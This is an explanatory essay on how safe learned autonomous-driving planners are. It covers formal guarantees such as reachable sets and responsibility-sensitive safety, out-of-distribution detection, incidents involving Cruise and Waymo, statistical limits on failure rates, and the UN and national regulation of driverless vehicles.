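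If other road users could do anything physically possible, their reachable sets would soon fill the road. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) therefore includes only behaviour that traffic law allows. The method assumes, for example, that other drivers obey the speed limit and stay out of lanes meant for the opposite direction, but they may still turn, brake or change lanes. Pek calls the resulting guarantee *legal safety*, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as the others behave legally. Omitting a traffic rule makes the reachable sets larger than necessary, so the car is more cautious but the proof still holds.

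The safety proof does not depend on the planner that proposes the plans, so a learned planner can be arbitrarily wrong in an unfamiliar scene without affecting it. This is a major advantage over the filters described so far. In more than a hundred tests with a BMW, and in simulations based on recorded traffic, some planners used machine learning and others ignored the other road users. Pek reports that the car carried out only safe plans in every scenario. But a hundred tests provide little evidence of how often real road users break the rules that the proof assumes they follow.

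### Promising not to cause an accident

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-systems developer Mobileye, make a similar promise in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* for a set of driving rules called *responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS). They point out that absolute safety is impossible on a shared road, because a car surrounded by others can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. The car could rule out that situation only by staying off the road. They instead promise that a car following RSS will never cause an accident. The five rules are not to hit anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on right of way, to take care where visibility is limited, and to avoid any accident that the car can avoid without causing another.

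The first rule becomes a minimum distance to the car in front. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars. In the worst case, the front car brakes at its maximum rate $b_f$, while the rear car accelerates at rate $a$ throughout its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at a gentler rate $b_r$. The safe distance is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

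or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. Because $b_r$ is smaller than $b_f$, the gap is always smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, so the proof has to check only those two moments.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes example values of $\rho = 0.3$ seconds, $a = 2$, $b_r = 4$ and $b_f = 8$ metres per second squared. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the safe distance is $9 + 0.09 + 117.05 - 56.25$, or about 70 metres. While the gap is larger, the car can drive as it likes. Once the gap shrinks to the limit, the car must begin braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The safe distance varies greatly with the assumptions:

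| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Example values | 70 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 81 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 103 m |
| Front car stops dead | 126 m |
| Rear car is on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s² | 187 m |

The rear car cannot measure how hard the front car can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than assumed, the proof fails and there may be an accident. Treating every car ahead as if it might stop instantly would remove this assumption, but would also prevent a normal flow of traffic. The researchers want regulators to choose the assumed values.

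RSS leaves out some events that are physically possible. Hasuo gives the example of a comet that hits the front car and stops it at once. The rear car might then crash, but it would not be to blame. This may be a sensible way to assign liability, but it does not protect the passenger from the crash, and a landslide across an unfamiliar road could have the same effect. The proof also covers only scenarios for which someone has written a rule, and Hasuo describes the number of driving scenarios as huge. In the architecture Hasuo recommends, a complex controller drives until a safety condition is about to fail, then a simple controller carries out the proven response. If no rule applies, as may well happen in an OOD scene, the complex controller keeps driving without a guarantee.

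### Worst-case planning only when a scene looks strange

Planning for everything a pedestrian could do makes a car very slow. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) therefore proposes SODA-MPC, which uses ordinary predictions most of the time and switches to the physical worst case when a detector raises an alarm. MPC stands for *model predictive control*, in which a planner optimises a whole plan, carries out the first part and then plans again.

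Ten small networks each predict the pedestrian's next position from the last 14 positions, and the system feeds the predictions back in as input to predict further ahead. In ordinary conditions, the planner avoids the average of the ten predicted paths. The alarm signal is the variance of the predicted positions along the direction where they spread most.

Contreras and colleagues set the alarm threshold using 100 recordings of people crossing a road. They held back one moment from each and trained the networks on the rest. The threshold is the 97th smallest of the 100 held-out signals, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of $4/101$, or about 4 percent. When the signal exceeds the threshold, the planner ignores the networks and avoids every point the pedestrian could reach at 4.5 metres per second. The planner goes back to the predictions when the signal falls again.

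The experiment tested each method in 20 simulated runs. In ten, the pedestrian followed a real recording. In the other ten, the pedestrian walked normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car, as someone might to commit insurance fraud. SODA-MPC had no collisions. It got past the pedestrian in six of the ten ordinary runs, compared with seven for a planner that always trusted the ensemble. That planner collided with the running pedestrian, and so did one with conformal margins based on the work of Lindemann and colleagues. A planner that always assumed the worst case avoided collisions but never reached its goal.

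As with UNISafe's threshold, the statistical guarantee covers false alarms but not misses. In the fraud runs, the detector failed to raise an alarm in 20 of 230 checks, or 8.7 percent, and all 20 misses came in the first two checks after the pedestrian changed direction. The planner replans about every 0.2 seconds, so two checks take about 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 10 metres per second travels 4 metres and the pedestrian almost 2. The pedestrian started about 40 metres ahead, which left room for the delay.

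With less room, the car could already be too close for any worst-case plan to succeed when the alarm goes off, because SODA-MPC checks only the predicted path in ordinary mode. In the stopping example, a car at 10 metres per second that is 20 metres from the pedestrian can no longer rule out a collision by braking. Pek's method avoids this problem because it verifies a fallback at every step. SODA-MPC saves time by skipping that check in ordinary mode, but its safety depends on the ensemble disagreeing early enough. Khan and Šiljak's networks disagreed less than usual when the floor became slippery, so a detector that relies on disagreement would not have raised an alarm.

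Contreras and colleagues also tested the detector on Trajectron++, a larger prediction system, using recorded city traffic. The detector missed 8.3 percent of 230 altered pedestrian paths and raised false alarms on 13.9 percent of 6,230 normal ones. They counted a path as detected if the signal crossed the threshold at any moment, so some detections may have come too late to be useful.

### Wrong limits and unseen objects

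Even with a perfect detector, the fallback would still depend on its assumed physical limits. A limit of 4.5 metres per second is reasonable for a person running, but someone on an electric scooter at 7 metres per second covers 19.6 metres in the 2.8 seconds the car needs to stop. That is 7 metres beyond the edge of the assumed disc. Similarly, if ice halves the braking rate, the car needs 28 metres to stop instead of 15.5, so a fallback that the planner verified for dry asphalt may end in a collision.

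*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the problem with a small four-rotor drone learning to fly up and down near the ground. The safety system let the learning program control the drone freely inside a region that was safe for all disturbances up to an assumed size, and took over at the edge. The researchers then switched on a fan, a disturbance the drone had never encountered. With the assumed limits alone, the drone could hit the ground. A second version of the system also checked whether the drone's motion still fitted the limits, and with this check the drone backed away in time.

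Fisac and colleagues point out that wide limits shrink the region in which the machine can act freely, but limits that are too narrow void the guarantee. The same dilemma applies to cars. Fisac and colleagues' check eases it, but like Cao and Bansal's filter, the check can respond only after the evidence has appeared.

Pek's method starts from the measured positions of other road users and a map of the road, so it computes no reachable set for an object that the sensors miss. A system that mistook the printed wall for open road would verify its fallback against an empty road and drive on. Planners can handle areas known to be hidden, such as the space behind a parked van, by assuming that someone may emerge from them, but this does not help when the sensors wrongly report that an area is empty. Hasuo lists perception errors among the problems RSS still has to solve, and names neural networks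 as a big source of them. The guarantee therefore still depends on a learned component, even if the planner contains none.

The flood is an easier case because the car's sensors can detect the water, even though they cannot show which lane is missing. If the planner treats every unrecognised surface as an obstacle, and the car can stop within its sensor range, the fallback will stop it before it reaches the water.

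### When the worst case blocks every path

In the stopping example, a pedestrian 3 metres from the car's path could reach it in 0.67 seconds. If braking is the car's only fallback, the car must be able to stop within that time, including its 0.3-second reaction time. It can therefore pass the pedestrian at no more than about 1.5 metres per second, which is walking pace. On a street with people on both pavements, it would have to drive that slowly the whole way.

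Robots in crowds face an extreme version of this, called the *freezing robot problem*. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that cautious predictions for many people can together rule out every path, so the robot stops. Better predictions of each person may not help, because people usually make room for one another. A robot that treats their paths as fixed will find no gap, even if it predicts those paths perfectly.

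*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) reduced freezing by more than 80 percent in difficult scenes. The robot predicts where it might get stuck and steers around that zone. But the method relies on predicted paths and learned collision avoidance, so it lacks the protection of a full reachable set.

It is less clear whether such planners are too cautious on ordinary roads. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* that planners based on reachable sets or RSS can be needlessly cautious in common situations such as following another car, but Pek found no excessive caution in tests with recorded traffic. Zhou and colleagues' planner rates each policy by its lowest estimate over an ensemble, so it becomes cautious only where data are scarce. In CARLA, it avoided collisions in rare scenes without lowering the average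 speed in typical ones. However, it depends on the ensemble to recognise rare scenes and on a reachable-set planner to handle them.

Safety filters refuse some safe actions because they have limited information about the situation. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove a lower limit on how many safe actions a filter must refuse if its only information about the situation is the list of numbers an encoder produces. They group recorded situations and actions into *cells* with similar numbers and similar actions, and assume that the filter makes one decision per cell.

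Suppose one cell contains 90 safe actions and 10 unsafe ones, and another contains only 10 safe actions. A filter that must accept no unsafe action has to refuse the whole first cell, including 90 percent of all the safe actions. Mootz and colleagues call this share the *overlap*. The proof applies the same count to all the cells, since the filter must refuse every safe action that shares a cell with an unsafe one. A trained filter can sometimes do better by separating cases within a cell, but it cannot separate a safe case from an unsafe one if the encoder gives both the same numbers.

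Their experiment used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The block appeared in the camera images, but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. When a filter refused an action, the ball braked. The overlap was 96 to 97 percent with the world model's own encoder, 94 to 96 percent with a version of that encoder also trained on safety labels, and 44 to 46 percent with a separate encoder trained on safety labels alone.

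They then trained a filter on each encoder's output and calibrated it to accept about 2 percent of unsafe actions. The table's first two columns show shares of the 109 runs in which the ball could reach its goal, and the last two show shares of all 150 runs.

| Filter's input | Reached goal | Stopped short | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| World model's encoder | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
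| World model's encoder with safety labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| True state from the simulator | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter and hit far fewer obstacles, though it hit walls more often than with the other two encoders. The world model's own encoder kept almost no information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes, moving the block turned a safe action into an unsafe one, and the filter using that encoder gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. Although this filter was too cautious in general and met its 2 percent target for unsafe actions overall, it accepted 15.3 percent of the actions that the block made unsafe.

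These results come from one maze and one world model, where braking was a nearly ideal fallback. In all 2,500 checked trials, the ball came to rest and touched nothing afterwards. Refusing a safe action therefore only caused delay, which is not always true on a road.

### When stopping or pulling over does harm

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the car braked hard but struck her before coming to a stop. It could then either stay where it was or pull over out of traffic. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car pulled over with the woman underneath. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the car moved about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7 miles per hour, which probably made her injuries worse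 (Anchorage Daily News, 2023).

Pulling over is often the right choice after a collision, because a stationary car can cause another one. Here the software chose the wrong fallback because it did not detect that someone was under the car. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company recalled the software on all 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay put in the same situation. The change deals with this case, but no single fallback suits every scene, since a car that always stayed put after a collision would do so even on a railway crossing.

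Stopping caused a different problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless taxis that stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell write in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (2025) that at least one city official said the cars had got in the way of emergency vehicles.

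Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo eventually paused the service and had the cars pull over and park.

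Cohen and Hutter's idealised agent also asks for help when it is unsure, and their theory assumes that nothing changes until the answer arrives. The power cut exposed a further problem. An unfamiliar event that affects a whole city makes every car ask at the same moment, so help is slowest when the most cars need it. The event may also cut the connection the cars use to ask. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage disabled mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen.

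A proof that one car will not collide does not cover the harm it can cause by blocking traffic, such as delaying an ambulance. Each stalled taxi could have satisfied such a proof while the fleet blocked the road. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and said they had worked in smaller outages. It responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively".

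## How far can measured hazard reductions stand in for a guarantee?

Engineers who cannot prove that a planner is safe can still run it many times, count the failures, and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If that limit is low enough, a passenger may accept it without a proof. But the limit applies only to scenes drawn from the same distribution as the test scenes, and the hard cases for a learned planner are those that rarely or never occur in its usual surroundings.

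### What a clean record shows

Suppose a planner gets through 50 independent test runs without a failure. If it fails with probability $p$ per run, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{50}$. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058.$$

A planner that fails in 5.8 percent of runs would still produce a clean record one time in 20. With one failure in 40 runs, the limit is the value of $p$ at which the chance of at most one failure is 5 percent:

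$$(1-p)^{40} + 40\,p\,(1-p)^{39} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.113.$$

The observed failure rate is only 2.5 percent, but the true rate could be about 11 percent.

Many robotics experiments are no larger than this. SODA-MPC avoided the pedestrian who ran straight at the car in all ten runs, but at 95 percent confidence the true collision rate could be as high as 26 percent. The SLS² planner had no failures in 35 runs with a jointed arm, which allows a failure rate as high as 8.2 percent. For $n$ runs without a failure, this upper limit is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many runs.

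*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to road deaths. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

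Demonstrating a fleet's safety takes the fewest miles when the fleet has caused no deaths. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 percent, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury are enough to show that a fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do.

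Driverless fleets have since grown from dozens of cars to thousands, so driving enough miles is now less of an obstacle. The calculation also assumes that every mile carries the same chance of failure. That assumption is harder to meet, because it holds only while the software and the mix of scenes stay the same.

### How a low average can hide a rare scene

Suppose one scene in a million is novel, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Write $\nu$ for this share, $h_f$ for the chance of a hazard in a familiar scene and $h_n$ for the chance in a novel one. The overall rate is

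$$H = (1-\nu)\,h_f + \nu\,h_n.$$

Suppose $h_f$ is one in a million and $h_n$ is 0.70, so the planner usually fails in novel scenes. The total is then 1.70 hazards per million scenes, of which 0.70 come from novel scenes. A more pessimistic planner that halves $h_n$ to 0.35 lowers the total to 1.35, a reduction of about a fifth.

Suppose the car moves to a city where novel scenes are ten times as common. The better planner's total rises to $1 + 10 \times 0.35 = 4.5$ hazards per million, more than two and a half times the worse planner's total in the old city.

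| Planner and place | Familiar scenes | Novel scenes | Total per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old planner, old city | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| New planner, old city | 1.0 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| Old planner, new city | 1.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| New planner, new city | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Ordinary driving is a poor way to detect the improvement. Even if engineers knew the old rate of 1.70 exactly, they would need about 38 million scenes, of which only about 38 would be novel, for an even chance of showing at 95 percent confidence that the new planner is better.

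If testers could stage novel scenes, a dozen might be enough to tell the two planners apart. The old planner would have five or fewer hazards in twelve such scenes only 4 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the new planner. This is a good reason to run tests like CARNOVEL, in which robust imitative planning removed about a third of a single model's failures. But a staged test estimates $h_n$ only for the scenes chosen for it, and it gives no information about $\nu$.

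### The record on city streets

The best evidence that a driving system can be safe without a proof comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who caused them.

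| Outcome of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact. Three serious crashes is a small count, but even the pessimistic end of the interval is an 85 percent reduction.

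The human figures come from police reports and official mileage data. Waymo weights them by where its cars drive, because crowded districts have more crashes than quiet ones. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. It doesn't correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way, so human drivers probably look somewhat safer than they are.

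Reductions vary widely by crash type. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. For pedestrians the figures are 93 and 7, and for cyclists 65 and 9. The reduction is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 169 expected and 88 actual. These include crashes in which another driver hits a robotaxi from behind, which a planner can do little to prevent. For head-on crashes that set off an airbag, the difference between 13 expected and 9 actual crashes could be chance.

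Outsiders can repeat most of this because the mileage and crash reports are public. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) describes the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin's analysis of nearly 100 million miles, which found 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. Slotkin used Waymo's data, so he checked the arithmetic more than the underlying reports.

Insurance claims are a separate source of evidence. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models. The second comparison matters because a new car with modern safety features might have fewer claims than the average car, whoever drives it.

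The comparison has several limits, most of which Waymo states itself. It does not adjust for the time of day. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is an easier standard than a sober, attentive driver. The figures are for cars that sometimes get advice from remote staff. To match police data, the count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, even those it may have contributed to.

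Waymo's 271.3 million miles do not settle the question of deaths, although the total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Their figure requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. In the meantime, Waymo uses simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

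For the streets in this record, the crash count is better evidence of safety than any theorem about learned planners. It doesn't depend on assumptions about model sets, ensembles or encoders, and it includes the strange scenes the fleet encountered, at the rate they occurred. If the cars keep driving on similar streets with similar software, we should expect similar results.

### New cities, new weather, new software

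To predict the hazard rate in a new place, engineers can in principle divide driving into types of scene and weight each type's hazard rate by how common it is there. If type $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of scenes in the new place and has hazard rate $h_i$, the overall rate is $\sum_i w_i h_i$. Traffic surveys can supply the shares, but the hazard rates have to come from driving experience, and they are less certain for scenes that have come up less often. A type of scene that occurs once in ten million miles would have occurred about 27 times in Waymo's record. If none of the 27 led to a crash, the crash rate in such scenes could still be 10.5 percent.

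The data don't cover some driving conditions at all. None of the five areas gets much snow, so neither the Waymo figures nor the human ones cover it. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

The results do, however, carry over fairly well between the five areas. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This is some reason for optimism about a sixth city of the same kind. It is weaker evidence about cities in general, because Waymo chooses where to operate and tests in stages before it opens a service. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes this staged testing.

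Driverless cars can run into trouble when the type of road changes, as Waymo's did on freeways. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV said the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and in one case three of them drove into a closed section of Highway 101. In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second time in 2026 that the company had halted them in California.

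Days later Waymo announced two recalls, which for a robotaxi usually means a software change. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then something briefly hid the officer from view.

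Road works and police officers are common, so these scenes may not be strictly out-of-distribution. They do show that a crash count can be a poor measure of dangerous behaviour. Waymo said that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A car that drives through an empty work zone adds miles but no crashes to the safety record, even though the same behaviour could kill a worker on another day.

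The recalls also cast doubt on the assumption that runs are independent, because all the cars in a fleet can share a fault, unlike a single human driver's misjudgement. The two recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If three cars with the same software enter the same closed road, they are repeating one mistake. Likewise, three cars that pass the same obstacle safely provide less evidence than three independent tests would.

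A software update changes the system whose safety was measured. Waymo pools miles across software versions, partly because separating them would leave too few for each. For serious-injury crashes, though, a new version could gather enough miles fairly quickly. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 of these crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one could show that the new version is no worse than they are, and the fleet drives millions of miles a week. But the public has to share the road with the new version while it drives those miles.

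Updates can also fail to fully fix the known problem they were meant to fix. In late 2025, Waymo changed its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the change had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo said all its cars had the new software by 17 November 2025. NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents happened after that date. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these incidents do not appear in the crash table either.

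### Looking for failures on purpose

Waiting for rare scenes is slow, and simulation allows engineers to make them common. They can then correct for the change with a method called *importance sampling*. Suppose scene $x$ has probability $f(x)$ in real traffic and $g(x)$ in the simulator, and let $c(x)$ be 1 if the planner crashes in that scene and 0 if it does not. After $n$ simulated scenes, the estimate of the real crash rate is

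$$\hat H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

Suppose a pedestrian dashes into the road at one crossing in 100,000, and engineers raise this rate to one in two in simulation. Each simulated dash then gets a weight of $10^{-5}/0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-5}$. If 1,000 simulated crossings include 500 dashes and 150 of them end in a collision, the estimated rate is $150 \times 2 \times 10^{-5} / 1{,}000$, or three collisions per million crossings. At the real dash rate, the engineers would have needed about 50 million simulated crossings to see 150 collisions.

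The estimate can go wrong in three ways. First, if real pedestrians dash ten times as often as the engineers believe, the true rate is ten times the estimate. This is another form of the uncertainty about $\nu$. Second, if the simulated car brakes better than the real one, $c(x)$ is wrong. Third, the formula counts only scenes that the simulator can produce. If $g(x)$ is zero for a dangerous scene that occurs in real traffic, such as a printed wall, that scene adds nothing to the estimate, and the simulated results don't reveal the omission.

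A more aggressive method searches for crashes without estimating how often they occur. A program changes a pedestrian's speed or a parked van's position, measures how close the planner came to a collision, and moves towards the settings that brought it closer. StressDream does something similar inside a learned video model. Engineers can reproduce each failure the search finds and retrain the planner on it. SAFER's staged crashes with pedestrians served the same purpose.

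A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret than one that finds a failure. If one in a million possible settings causes a failure, a million random trials have a 37 percent chance of missing them all. A directed search does better if the planner comes measurably closer to failing as the settings approach one that causes a failure. But if the planner fails only when one particular pattern of shadow crosses the road, the neighbouring settings may look perfectly safe and give the search no direction to follow.

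When a search for crashes finds none, the usual confidence limit for a record with no failures does not apply. That limit assumes that trials are drawn independently from the scenes the car will encounter, but a search chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones. Ten thousand failed attempts to cause a crash might be stronger evidence of safety than ten thousand ordinary trips without one, but no standard formula converts them into a failure rate.

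A search becomes a proof when it covers every possibility, as reachable-set methods do for the movements other road users could make within assumed limits. Even then, someone has to show that the modelled scene includes what matters in the real one.

Staged tests also become less useful over time. Once developers know a scenario, they can train on it, as they could with the CARLA Challenge, and it then measures performance only on familiar material. Regulators face the same problem because a fair official test has to be repeatable, and a repeatable test soon becomes familiar. Keeping some scenarios secret delays this until developers have seen enough results to guess them.

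### What regulators accept in place of a proof

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require much less than a mathematical guarantee of safety. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and keep monitoring the system once it is on the market.

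The rules set few fixed tests. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring and its *safety case* than on pass-or-fail criteria, according to a session report in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which the forum belongs to. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a "structured, evidence-based argument" that a vehicle is safe enough for the market.

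A safety case can combine kinds of evidence that are inadequate separately. For example, a car manufacturer might use crash statistics for ordinary streets, simulation for rare events, and a proof that the car can always stop in time. The manufacturer would have to defend the proof's assumptions, such as a top speed of 4.5 metres per second for pedestrians. Measurements can support the guarantee directly by testing these assumptions. A fleet can record how often pedestrians move faster than assumed, or how often the car in front brakes harder than assumed, whether or not a crash follows.

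Monitoring of this kind can also give warning before anyone gets hurt. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, summarises a European Commission study that used recordings of human driving, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, to test whether simple measures could distinguish crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the estimated time to a collision scored 0.832. But these measures would have missed Waymo's trips through closed lanes if no other vehicle was nearby. To decide what to measure, a manufacturer needs some idea of what might go wrong.

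The quality of a safety case also depends on its simulations. A June 2026 proposal, summarised in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and to identify its limitations. This would help an auditor notice that a simulator has no snow or floods, but not that it lacks scenes neither the manufacturer nor the auditor has thought of.

The UN rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. UN News expected them to enter into force about a month after the vote, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The dates may refer to different regulations. By October 2026, officials had begun workshops on how to apply both and were working on a second phase. Japan has raised the problem that auditors may be unable to reconstruct why an end-to-end system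 acted as it did. A British paper suggests possible requirements for what a car must do when expected remote support is unavailable, as partly happened during the San Francisco power cut.

Two industry standards take a similar approach. ISO 21448, published in its full form in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. Developers following it look for unknown dangerous scenarios and deal with known ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover but prescribes no pass mark for driving. Neither standard treats a failure to find more problems as proof that there are none. Regulators still refer to ISO 21448, and a Dutch proposal of October 2026 for managing AI in vehicles builds on it.

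Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, and nobody has crash statistics for careful and competent drivers alone. The UN rules have similar wording, and in May 2026 Britain suggested that manufacturers should explain how they interpret that standard, according to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They might compare the system with a model of a good driver, or define how a good driver would behave.

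The United States relies more on correcting problems after cars are on the road. Companies report crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate and seek recalls, and states such as California can restrict permits. Crash reports and investigations give regulators real evidence, but only after incidents have happened. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the federal government is developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road.

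There is a serious argument for accepting less than proof. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that cars in wide use would cover more miles, learn faster and improve sooner. If a fleet really has 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, keeping it off the streets until it is proven safe would lead to many avoidable injuries and deaths. The argument assumes that the average crash rate stays low as the fleet expands, and that unfamiliar scenes cause crashes one at a time. An earthquake, or a faulty update that reaches thousands of cars overnight, could cause more harm in a day than years of monitoring would suggest.

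Waymo uses its own safety case, not its crash record, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It uses the record to check whether that process worked. In July 2026, NHTSA began asking for comments, due by 31 July 2027, on new voluntary guidance. The guidance may cover safety cases, as well as work zones and encounters with emergency responders, both of which caused problems for Waymo's cars in autumn 2026.
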